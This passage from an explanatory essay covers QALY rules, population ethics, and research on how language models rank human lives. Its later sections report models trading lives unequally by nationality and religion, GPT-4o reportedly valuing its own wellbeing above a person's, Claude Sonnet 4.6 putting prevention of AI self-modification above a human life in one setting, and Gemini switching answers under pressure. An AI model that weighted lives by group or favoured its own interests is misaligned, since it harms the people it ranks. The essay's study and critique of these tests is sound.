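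A broader rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), took effect on 8 July 2024. It applies to hospitals, state health programmes and others that receive the department's money. They may not deny or limit care using any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability, or refuse treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. The rule does not ban QALYs altogether, so a state can still use them to compare how well two drugs relieve pain.

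HHS revised the rule in May 2026 but left its main parts in place. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (HHS, 2026) only gave organisations another year to make their websites and apps accessible. The government still uses QALYs for other purposes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) includes a monetary value per QALY for weighing the costs and benefits of new regulations.

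Some members of Congress want to go further and ban QALYs from all federally funded health programmes. The House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for such a ban in February 2024, as the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reported, but the bill did not become law. A similar bill, the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), went to committee in June 2025. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it since.

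The 2024 rule bars a hospital that receives HHS money from denying the disabled patient the ventilator on the ground that she would gain 12 QALYs and the other patient 20. The hospital could still treat the other patient first if he were more likely to survive. The rule is less clear about a patient whose disability leaves her 15 years to live instead of 20, because the hospital could argue that it counted each of her years in full and that she had fewer of them. The rule does not cover a carmaker that takes no HHS money, so it does not stop that company's self-driving cars from using health scores to decide whom to hit.

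## Counting the children a survivor might have

Life-years and QALYs measure what the patients themselves would gain. A machine that maximises aggregate welfare would also have to count the wellbeing of any children the survivors go on to have. The Seattle committee considered living children who stood to lose a parent, whereas the children discussed here will exist only if their parent survives.

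Suppose a hospital can save either a 25-year-old woman or two 60-year-olds. The woman has a chronic illness and would live to 70 if treated, a gain of 45 years. The 60-year-olds would each live to 84, a combined gain of 48 years. The hospital should save the two 60-year-olds whether it counts lives or years.

Suppose the woman would have two children, who would each live for 80 years, while the 60-year-olds will have no more children. Saving her then leads to three lives instead of two, and to 45 + 160 = 205 years instead of 48. This reverses the ranking, and it would take nine 60-year-olds to exceed her total in years.

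Her children may have children too. Each grandchild has another parent, who might otherwise have had a child with somebody else, so it seems fair to credit each of the woman's descendants with only half of his or her children. If every couple has two, she adds two people in every generation. Other birth rates give very different totals:

| Children per couple | Extra people in ten generations | Extra people in twenty generations | 60-year-olds needed to outweigh her, counting ten generations |
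|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 40 | 69 |
| 2.4 | 52 | 373 | 175 |

Ten generations take about 300 years, and nobody knows how many children couples will have in 2200. Yet a forecast of those births now affects the choice far more than anything a doctor could find out about the three patients. The philosopher John Broome adds in *Should We Value Population?* (2005) that human populations do not seem to return to their old size after a change. A few extra people now probably mean extra people in every later generation.

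### What a new life adds

Whether these descendants should count is a question in population axiology, the study of how to rank outcomes that differ in who ever lives or in how many people do. Greaves's *Population axiology* includes the choice between young patients and patients past reproductive age among the field's practical problems. The table applies four views to the woman and her two children and leaves out later generations. One year of life counts as one unit of wellbeing, *N* is the number of people who ever live, and *Q* is their average lifetime wellbeing.

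| View | Value of an outcome | What the two children add | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 160 | The woman |
| Average | Q | About 160 minus twice the average | The woman, if the average is below 78.5 |
| Critical-level | N × (Q − α) | 160 − 2α | The woman, if α is below 78.5 |
| Person-affecting | Gains and losses to people who exist either way | Nothing | The two 60-year-olds |

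On the total view, a new person's wellbeing counts as much as the same amount given to somebody already alive, so the children's 160 units outweigh the 3 that the hospital gives up by not treating the 60-year-olds.

On the average view, a child improves the world only if the child's life is better than average. The average covers everyone who ever lives, so which patient to save depends on how long people lived in the Middle Ages and how long they will live in the year 3000, which seems irrelevant to the choice.

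On the average view, a death can also count as an improvement. Suppose three people have wellbeing levels of 9, 8 and 4, an average of 7. If the third person dies, the average among the living rises to 8.5. The rule would therefore favor a car hitting the unhappiest pedestrian. Defenders can avoid this by averaging over everyone who ever lives, because, as Broome points out, killing people does not remove them from that population. An early death then usually lowers the average by making the victim's own life worse.

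But the problem returns once the victim's children count. Suppose the woman's two children would have lives worth 50 each, in a world where the average is 80. Together they would fall short of the average by 60, while she would gain only 45 from treatment. The average would be higher if she died, so the hospital should let her die even if nobody else needed the treatment.

On critical-level views, a new life makes the world better only if its value exceeds a fixed level, α. If α is 30, each of the woman's children adds 50. A child whose life was worth living but worth less than 30 would count against saving her. Like the average view, critical-level views imply that adding a few people whose lives are miserable can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Variable-value views resemble the total view in small populations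 and the average view in large ones, so at today's population size they would probably treat the woman much as the average view does.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Never existing would not be worse for the children the woman might have, because there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Their happiness therefore gives the hospital no reason to save her.

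Most people who accept this still think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. If the hospital counted bad lives and ignored good ones, the children the woman might have could only weaken the case for saving her. If she would have two children, each with a 2% chance of a life worth −80, they would lower the value of saving her by 3.2 on average, however happy they were likely to be.

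### Broome's argument against neutrality

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. More exactly, the intuition is that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, for a wide range of possible lives. Broome shares the intuition and tried to preserve it, but concluded in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that it could not be made consistent.

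The simplest reading, that a world with the extra person is exactly as good as a world without, leads to a contradiction. Suppose the woman could have a child who would live to either 60 or 80. If each outcome is as good as having no child, the two are equally good. But the longer life is better, since it is better for the child and worse for nobody.

The intuition might instead mean that the two worlds are not precisely comparable. Broome compares this to the choice faced by a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to either look after his mother or join the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, but they were not equally good either, because a slight improvement to one would not have made it better than the other. On this reading, a child living to 80 can be better than the same child living to 60, even though neither outcome is better or worse than having no child.

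Broome objects that neutrality then becomes "greedy", meaning that a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out something bad. In his example, a man lives to 80 and a certain woman never exists. Adding her, with a life in the neutral range, makes things no worse. Now suppose the man dies at 60 instead, but she becomes so much better off that the change is an improvement overall. The final outcome is then no worse than the first, even though the only differences are that the man has lost 20 years, which is bad, and that the woman exists, which was supposed to be neutral.

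The neutral range can cancel out gains in the same way. Suppose the hospital has only the 25-year-old to treat. Treatment gives her 45 more years, which is clearly good, and she goes on to have two children. If the neutral range is wide enough, saving her is no better than letting her die. This becomes more likely the more descendants she has. Broome sees the same implication for global warming, which will kill a great many people but will also change the size of the population. With a neutral range, the change in population could stop all those deaths from making the world worse. He finds this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of wellbeing. That leads back to a critical level, or to the total view if the level is zero.

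Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition can be defended if correctly interpreted. One could accept greediness as a normal result of incomparability. If Sartre's student could not compare his options, adding a small benefit to one would not make it better than the other. But this defence is of little use to a hospital, because a hospital that accepted it could hardly ever say that saving a young person was better than not saving her.

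### The repugnant conclusion and replaceable people

The total view avoids these difficulties but has a well-known problem. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original version, in which ten billion or more people all live extremely well, yet a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. If the ten billion have lives worth 80 each, their total is 800 billion, and slightly more than 800 billion people with lives worth 1 each would have a higher total.

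The same arithmetic applies to the hospital on a small scale. If each of the woman's two children had a life worth only 2, she would count for 49 and the two 60-year-olds for 48. The hospital would then let the 60-year-olds die because she would have children whose lives were barely worth living.

One can reach the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view. *Population Ethics*, an online guide, explains how through Parfit's mere addition paradox. Suppose, for example, that 100 people have a wellbeing level of 10. Adding another 100 people at a level of 6, without affecting the first group, does not seem to make things worse. Having all 200 people at 8.5 instead seems better than this unequal world, since the total, the average and equality all increase. So 200 people at 8.5 are better than 100 people at 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population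 with lives barely worth living is better than the original 100 people.

Critical-level views replace the repugnant conclusion with a milder one, in which the huge population's lives are just above α. Parfit (2016) grants that this is much less repugnant if such lives are reasonably good, as Broome supposes they are. But a higher α makes the sadistic conclusion worse, because it means that adding more of the lives worth living counts as bad.

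Some philosophers think the repugnant conclusion is acceptable because people are bad at imagining billions of small benefits, and because a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it. The Economist reports that 29 scholars signed a paper in 2021 stating that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

A related worry is that the total view makes people replaceable. If a new life counts as much as a saved one, a birth can make up for a death. Suppose a hospital can afford either to give a 60-year-old another 24 years or to provide fertility treatment that leads to a child who lives for 80 years. On the total view, the hospital should let the 60-year-old die and pay for the fertility treatment.

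McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, tries to reduce this problem by giving the benefits of being created less weight than the benefits of being saved. In support, he argues that a dying patient can think that he would have lived longer if the decision had gone the other way, while a child who is never conceived can't think this.

A discount has to be steep to make much difference. The 60-year-old comes before the fertility treatment only if the child's 80 years count for less than 30% of their full value. In the choice between the woman and the two 60-year-olds, the woman comes first even if her children's 160 years count for 2% of their full value, because they have to make up a gap of only 3 years. If the hospital counts lives instead of years, each child has to count for more than half a life for her to come first.

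McMahan doubts that the lives of possible children could have zero weight. If a couple will have a child anyway, it seems better for them to have one who lives to 80 than a different one who lives to 60. He finds it hard to see how the extra 20 years could matter if a whole 80-year life gives no reason to create someone. He also thinks most people would find human extinction appalling partly because so many good lives would never exist.

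### What the impossibility theorems show

Every view so far has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that this is not just a failure to find the right formula. No ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
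- A tiny gain for one person does not outweigh giving excellent lives, instead of barely good ones, to a large enough number of others.
- Lowering one of the best-off people slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- Adding some number of terrible lives is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

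The total view fails the last condition, because it implies that enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. The average and critical-level views fail the fourth condition. The theorem shows that at least one condition is false, but not which one.

Arrhenius assumes that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Dropping this assumption does not help much, because he has a version of the theorem about what people ought to choose, in which every available action is wrong. One could also deny that a finite series of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Some goods could then matter more than any quantity of lesser ones, but there would have to be a sharp break somewhere between lives that seem almost equally good.

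A programmer therefore can't wait for a formula that satisfies everyone before deciding whether the woman's children count, because leaving them out is also a decision that needs justification.

### Whether a hospital may leave descendants out

Health economists almost always leave out the children a patient might go on to have. According to The Economist, Britain's guidelines on infertility treatment consider the benefits to the mother but not the value of the child's life, even though the treatment is meant to produce a child.

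*The Economics of Risks to Life* (Arthur 1979) is a rare but partial exception. Arthur estimated that the average American killed on the road would otherwise have had another 0.32 children, compared with 0.02 for someone who died of cancer. His model counts these children only through the effect of population growth on everyone's lifetime welfare, not for their own wellbeing. With American data from 1975, this effect was negative, and his results imply that each expected child reduced the value of saving a young person's life by about $67,000.

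Uncertainty is a weak reason for ignoring the children a survivor might have. Nobody can be sure how many children a particular woman will have, but on average 25-year-olds will have more than 60-year-olds. Uncertainty is a better reason for ignoring later generations, because the errors multiply and because extra people may leave others better or worse off. Economists could give later generations less weight by discounting future wellbeing, but Broome objects that a constant discount rate would make the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War.

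Uncertainty about which moral view is right may even favour counting descendants. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider a method that averages the value of an outcome over the theories one finds plausible. As the number of lives grows, the total and critical-level views dominate the result, even if one thinks they are probably false. Suppose the hospital gives the total view a 10% chance of being right and a person-affecting view 90%. Saving the woman scores 0.1 × 157 − 0.9 × 3 = 13, so the method favours saving her. This assumes that a unit of wellbeing means the same thing in both theories, which a defender of the person-affecting view could reject. The method also gives the most influence to whichever theory assigns the largest values, which is a reason to distrust it here.

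Fairness to the childless is a stronger reason not to count future children. Suppose another woman is exactly like the first but cannot have children. She counts for 45 and the first woman for 205, which is 4.6 times as much. Groups with high birth rates would also take priority over groups with low ones. Since high house prices discourage people from starting families, a patient could lose priority because she couldn't afford a larger home.

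None of this shows that the first woman's children would have no value. Shin (2003) reports in *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"* that Broome deliberately set fairness aside in a lecture on the subject, because fairness is a separate question from which outcome is better. A hospital can therefore accept that saving the mother might lead to a better outcome and still refuse to rank patients by fertility.

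The claims of existing people support the same policy, because the hospital owes a justification to its three patients but not to children who may never exist. Broome similarly suggests that governments may have no responsibility to increase the population, since most people think a couple does nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better.

This is a good reason to ignore descendants when choosing between patients, since a hospital's job is to treat the people who need care. It is a much weaker reason to ignore them in a decision that could end humanity. An AI system that never counted future births would treat extinction as bad only for its effects on people already alive.

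### Why a newborn might come after a young adult

Counting descendants does not explain why many people would save a young adult before a newborn. In Arthur's figures, an average American newborn could expect to have 0.92 children and a 20-year-old 0.88, and the newborn has more years ahead. The complete lives system ranks infants below adolescents mainly because of what others have invested in the adolescents. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan offers a reason that depends only on the person who dies.

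Philosophers usually measure how bad a death is by comparing the life the person had with the longer life they would have had. McMahan accepts this comparison for most adults but thinks it gives the wrong answer for deaths at the start of life. He believes we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably close to 28 weeks. The comparison implies that dying just after that point is the worst death anyone can suffer, worse than a teenager's, and he finds this hard to believe.

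His time-relative interest account adds a second factor, which is how strongly the individual's mind at the time of death is connected to the mind that would have enjoyed the later years. These connections include memories, character, desires and intentions. A 25-year-old has plans that her later self would carry out and experiences that she would remember. A newborn has almost no such connections, so its interest in its own future is weak even though that future is long.

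McMahan gives no formula, but we can illustrate the idea by multiplying the years lost by the strength of the person's connection to their future. If that strength is 0.1 for the newborn and 0.9 for the 25-year-old, the newborn's loss of 80 years counts as 8 and the 25-year-old's loss of 45 years counts as 40.5. The same reasoning would give less weight to a patient with advanced dementia, which anyone who favours equal weighting has reason to resist.

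A machine that maximises aggregate welfare could not use these figures directly in its decision rule, because McMahan is measuring how great a misfortune death is for the individual, not how much worse it makes the world. The newborn's death still removes 80 years of wellbeing from the total.

Broome objects that a person's interests at different ages could conflict. Suppose a woman's psychological connection to herself at 95 is stronger at 30 than at 90. At 90, a painful treatment that would keep her alive until 95 may be against her interest, although at 30 she had reason to make sure she could not refuse it. McMahan doubts that memory could work this way, because anything she remembers at 95 from her thirties must also have been stored in her brain at 90. He also thinks such conflicts can be reasonable. For example, a young idealist who expects to become selfish may sensibly sign away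 his future inheritance.

Broome also says that, looking back, he would have lost a great deal by dying as an infant. McMahan replies that Broome has an interest in having survived infancy only because he did survive, so no infant's death can frustrate such an interest. If hospitals had to count such interests, they would also have to count people's interest in having been conceived, and contraception would need a justification too.

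## What language models do when made to choose between lives

The Munich motion planner and the life-year formulas use weights that somebody wrote down. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no written list of such weights. It learns from human writing, and its developers then train it to be helpful and harmless. If it ranks some lives above others, probably nobody chose the ranking, and researchers have to estimate it from the model's answers. Most researchers use forced choices, which don't let the model abstain or draw lots.

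### Calculating an exchange rate between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated how many lives of one nationality a model would trade for one life of another. They described two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness, and asked the model which it preferred. It could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter whichever option it stands for.

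They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is a half. If x is ahead by 1 and both spreads are 1, it is 0.76. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that fit all the answers best.

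For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve through the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here *N* is the number saved, *b* is the utility of saving one person (because ln 1 is 0), and *a* measures how much difference further people make. To find how many American lives equal one Japanese life, one sets the two utilities equal and solves for *N*:

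N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) ÷ a_US)

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and saving one Japanese patient has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American. The exponent is then 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, so *N* is about 10.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, traded roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also traded about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, although the researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. In a choice between one Japanese patient and three Americans, any weight above 3 favors the Japanese patient, so a hospital system that acted on a weight of 10 would let the three Americans die.

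### What the curve adds

Because the last formula is exponential, a high rate can come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a slight one combined with a weak response to the number of people saved. Suppose all the spreads are 1. With the figures above, the model would pick one Japanese patient over one American 79% of the time, and 100 Americans over one American 95% of the time. If *a* is instead 0.1 and the gap in utility is 0.23, the rate is still 10, but the model would pick the Japanese patient only 56% of the time, and 100 Americans over one only 63% of the time.

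The exchange rate can also change with the size of the groups. If *a* is 0.5 for Americans and 0.4 for Japanese people, and one Japanese life is valued the same as 10 American lives, then 100 Japanese lives are valued the same as about 400 American lives, a rate of 4 to 1. The rate is the same for all group sizes only if both groups have the same *a*.

A logarithmic curve also differs from the decision rule, under which ten deaths are ten times as bad as one. Going from 1 person saved to 10 adds as much utility on the curve as going from 10 to 100. A model that followed the curve would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 1 or 100, even though the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. The example is relevant to real models because Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable ones valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its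 possible results.

The researchers had good evidence that the utilities were more than noise. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, most of which had nothing to do with saving lives. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o's rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added spelling mistakes or relabelled the options. In larger models, they could also predict the utilities fairly well from the model's internal activity. This suggests that something like a ranking exists inside the model, but does not show that the model would use it to decide who lives.

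The larger models also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much the same text. If they are right, a hospital that consulted models from several companies might get the same bias from all of them.

### Spelling out who dies

A critic who had rerun the study's published code argued in an online discussion that models might be treating the question as a choice between two pieces of news. The question asked which state of the world the model preferred, without stating that saving one group meant losing the other.

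The critic compared a report of someone surviving malaria in Nigeria with a report of someone surviving it in the United States. The Nigerian report is plainly good news, but the American one also implies that someone caught malaria in a country where it is rare, which may point to an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the Nigerian report without thinking that a Nigerian's life is worth more.

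The critic then rewrote the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die, and GPT-4o's rates moved much closer to equality. The rate fell from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The table shows the change for nationality, and its last column shows what a system would do if it acted on the rate.

| Test of GPT-4o | American lives per Japanese life | Americans it would let die to save one Japanese patient |
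|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | About 10 | Up to about nine |
| Rerun, original wording | 6.2 | Up to six |
| Rerun, deaths spelled out | 1.7 | One |

At a rate of 1.7, the model would no longer sacrifice several people to save one. But it would still choose a Japanese patient over an American with the same chance of survival, and sometimes over an American with a better chance. A Japanese patient with a 60% chance of surviving treatment would count for 1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02, slightly more than an American who was certain to survive.

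Mantas Mazeika replied that his team had deliberately asked about news, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the two outcomes excluded each other. He did not expect a different question to produce identical utilities. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it undermines the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten lives for one, because a trade is a decision about who will be saved and the original question did not clearly ask for such a decision.

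The critic had similar doubts about another result. Mazeika and colleagues compared wellbeing measured in QALYs and found that GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they called selfish. When the critic tried some of these comparisons on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, it gave far more weight to QALYs for "you" than to QALYs for "you" described as an AI assistant. The smaller model may have interpreted "you" as a person.

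The name given to a group can matter as much as the rest of the question. When another writer later applied a similar method to newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms largely describe the same people, so the difference probably reflects the tone in which writers use each phrase. It cannot be a weight the model gives to those people's lives.

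### Allowing a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on forcing it to choose. The model compared every pair of 11 countries from the earlier study, in both directions. One version used a four-point scale with no midpoint, so the model had to favour one country at least slightly. The other used a five-point scale that included "No preference".

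On the four-point scale the model again ranked some countries above others. On the five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Similarly, Bigman and Gray had found that most people chose to treat old and young equally when given that option.

The result doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not calculate how many lives it would trade. If GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities and had only been breaking ties, its preference should disappear as soon as the groups differ in size, so it would save two Americans before one Japanese patient. A rate of 6 or 10 needs further explanation, such as the ambiguity about news or a weak response to numbers.

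Mazeika and colleagues allowed for one kind of tie-breaking, in which a model with no preference always answers "A". They asked each question in both orders, so such a model's answers are split evenly between the two outcomes and the calculation treats them as equal. They found that this made the utilities fit better, which suggests that models do use a fixed letter to express indifference. But swapping the order doesn't help if a model breaks ties by nationality, because it would choose the same country in either position and appear to have a real preference.

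A neutral answer is also open to doubt. Developers train chatbots to avoid prejudiced statements, so "No preference" may only be what the model has learned to say on sensitive subjects. It might still favour one patient when a task requires a name. But the forced answer does not necessarily reveal a true preference that the neutral one hides, because both were answers to a questionnaire and had no consequences for a patient.

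Khan and colleagues found that small changes also affected models' answers to other questions. They gave five models survey questions about values and reversed the order of the possible responses, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. They recommend that researchers who run such tests publish their plans beforehand and then look for changes that would overturn the result.

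### Letting the model reason

Mazeika himself raised the other major challenge in the same online discussion, where he said that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the answers without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements. He gave no figures there, so it is unclear how much inequality remained.

If he is right, the most alarming rates apply to a way of using models that a careful hospital would avoid, since a doctor choosing who gets a ventilator can wait a few seconds while a model works through the case. There may not be time for that when a car's brakes fail, but there are few reasons to have a language model steer a car.

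But reasoning does not always make answers more equal or more stable. Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons first substantially changed several of their preferences. Reasoning can lead a model to disregard nationality as irrelevant, but it can also produce an argument for favouring somebody.

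### Changing the task

A request to write or decide something may involve a judgement between lives, though people rarely ask a model outright whose life it prefers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the surrounding task affects that judgement, using more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered the same questions in five settings: on their own, or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

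About half of the choices compared 15 countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy. The others involved 50 outcomes, including money, animal lives, advantages for AI systems, and deaths prevented or years of life added in seven regions.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same across settings, with an average agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This is because a model that puts saving a life above receiving money in an essay usually does so in a news article too. The rankings agreed much less within the outcomes about human life. For Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, agreement on these fell to 0.42 between the two settings that differed most, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it never fell below 0.96.

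This helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found such stable rankings when they changed the language or spelling, or put unrelated software code before the question. Most of their outcomes were easy to rank, and a few changes among closely matched ones would hardly affect the overall agreement. Their changes also left the model's task the same. In one of the models Trhlik and colleagues tested, changing the task significantly altered the country rankings in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how much randomness the model used.

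They also calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes in every setting by dividing one utility by the other. For each pair, they then divided the largest rate by the smallest. The median of these ratios averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 2.47-fold shift is in a ratio of utilities, for pairs that cover all 50 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated numbers of people instead, so the figure does not show that the number of lives a model treats as equal to one life changes 2.47-fold. For pairs of money and a human life, the median shift is 1.89-fold. Part of any such shift is also noise, because the largest of five imperfect estimates will always exceed the smallest. Ratios are especially erratic when a utility is close to zero. If one outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the other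 stays at 1, the ratio changes threefold, although the model's preferences have barely moved.

In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions in the video script and in no region in the other three settings. Someone who tested it with only the bare question would have concluded that it always put the human life first.

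### Crash dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares 75 versions of various models with the Moral Machine's human players. Most versions judged 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reasoned at length judged 5,000. Each version received a score for all nine factors, including number of lives, age and social status, calculated in the same way as the human effects. The distance between a model and the players is

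D = √(Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²)

where mᵢ is the model's effect for factor *i* and hᵢ is the human one.

Larger models made choices closer to the players'. For models with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the distance was about 21% smaller, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length were closer than others, especially among the smaller models. Once size was taken into account, newer models were no closer than older ones, though nearly all of them came out in 2024 or 2025.

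You can't tell from a smaller distance how a model treats number, age or status, because the distance combines all nine factors. The table uses the human effects to show how far several imaginary models would be from the players. Each model matches the players exactly on every factor not mentioned.

| How the model differs from the human players | Distance |
|---|---|
| Ignores social status | 0.35 |
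| Favours high status twice as strongly | 0.35 |
| Ignores status, fitness and gender | 0.40 |
| Always saves the larger group | 0.49 |
| Ignores the number of lives | 0.51 |
| Always saves the larger group and ignores age, status, fitness and gender | 0.80 |

A model that ignores status gets the same score as one that favours executives over homeless people twice as strongly as the players did. The last model comes closest to equal weighting and has by far the worst score.

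The smaller distances in the study therefore show that larger models reproduce the players' average choices more closely, not that their moral judgement is better. This may be useful for predicting people's choices, but it is a poor reason to let a model control a car.

It also means that reasoning can have two effects that seem to conflict. According to Mazeika, reasoning moved exchange rates between lives towards equality, while in the crash dilemmas it moved models towards human averages, which are unequal. Both can happen if a model's quick answers are more lopsided than people's. For instance, reducing an exaggerated preference for high status from 0.7 to 0.35 would bring a model closer to both equality and the players' average.

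### One scientist or two strangers

A person's social status can also outweigh the number of lives at stake in a model's choice. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) tested several models on a version of the trolley problem with two people on one track and a scientist on the other. The Chinese model DeepSeek often chose to save the scientist, giving "the greater benefit to society" as the reason, although the question included no information about the other two people.

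This is a judgement of social worth, much like those the Seattle committee made, because a job title alone doesn't show that the scientist would save anyone. The model also had no reason to assume that neither stranger was a surgeon.

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen gave OpenAI's models a stronger case, in which a medical researcher was on the verge of a breakthrough. The models discussed the arguments at length and usually avoided a decision, but sometimes saved the researcher when asked to play a role. Google's Gemini had to give the last seat in an escape rocket to either a child or an elderly person. It first chose the child because the child had more years ahead. After repeated prompting, it switched to the elderly person because their wisdom might help the group, and then kept contradicting itself.

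Gemini's change of answer under persistent pressure is worrying for a different reason than DeepSeek's choice. A patient's relative could press a hospital's model in the same way, which would give patients with articulate families an advantage unrelated to need. A published rule that the model could not alter would protect the other patients.

These tests give only a rough picture. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen wrote the questions by hand, with at least five wordings for each type of dilemma, and do not report how many times each model made each choice, so "often" could describe a handful of answers. They also insisted on a decision when models tried to stay neutral. The results show that DeepSeek could put a scientist before two strangers, but we can't estimate from them how often it would do so in use.

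### From test answers to real decisions

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predicted answers other than "A" and "B". They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to other answers, but these questions, like the ones about patients, were hypothetical.

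A model helping a hospital allocate ventilators would be given medical records, survival estimates and the hospital's rules, not just a nationality and a number. Any of these might affect its choices more than the small changes in wording that moved GPT-4o's rates. The extra information could outweigh a bias or give it new ways to operate, for example through a patient's name or address.

Commenters on the exchange-rate study have suggested more realistic tests. A researcher could ask a model to compare charities, advise on a military conflict or run a simulated company whose work carries a small risk of death, then change only the nationality of the people affected and see whether the model's choices changed. If the model accepted ten times as much workplace danger for American employees as for Japanese ones, that would support the claim that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese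 life much better than a questionnaire can.

Even without such tests, the small preferences that remain after a question is reworded matter, because a weight only slightly above 1 decides every tie. Suppose hospitals using the same model choose 1,000 times a year between one patient from group A and one from group B, with equal prospects. If they drew lots, about 500 patients from each group would get the treatment. If the model consistently gave group A a weight of 1.01, all 1,000 patients from group A would get it and none from group B. Individual doctors have biases too, but their biases differ, whereas every copy of a model may break ties in the same direction.

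The criticisms therefore cast much more doubt on the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten people for one than on the claim that it would treat people unequally. They also suggest a partial remedy. A hospital could let the model report a tie, as GPT-4o did for every pair of countries when it had the option, and then draw lots with a random number generator. Asking the model to pick at random would be less safe, since models with no preference may choose the same answer letter each time. The hospital would need to arrange the draw in advance, because leaving the ventilator unused after a tie would let both patients die.

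Developers can also try to change these preferences with further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. The training raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that preferences can be changed, but somebody still has to decide what they should be, since the same training would teach the model to prefer saving executives if the assembly did.

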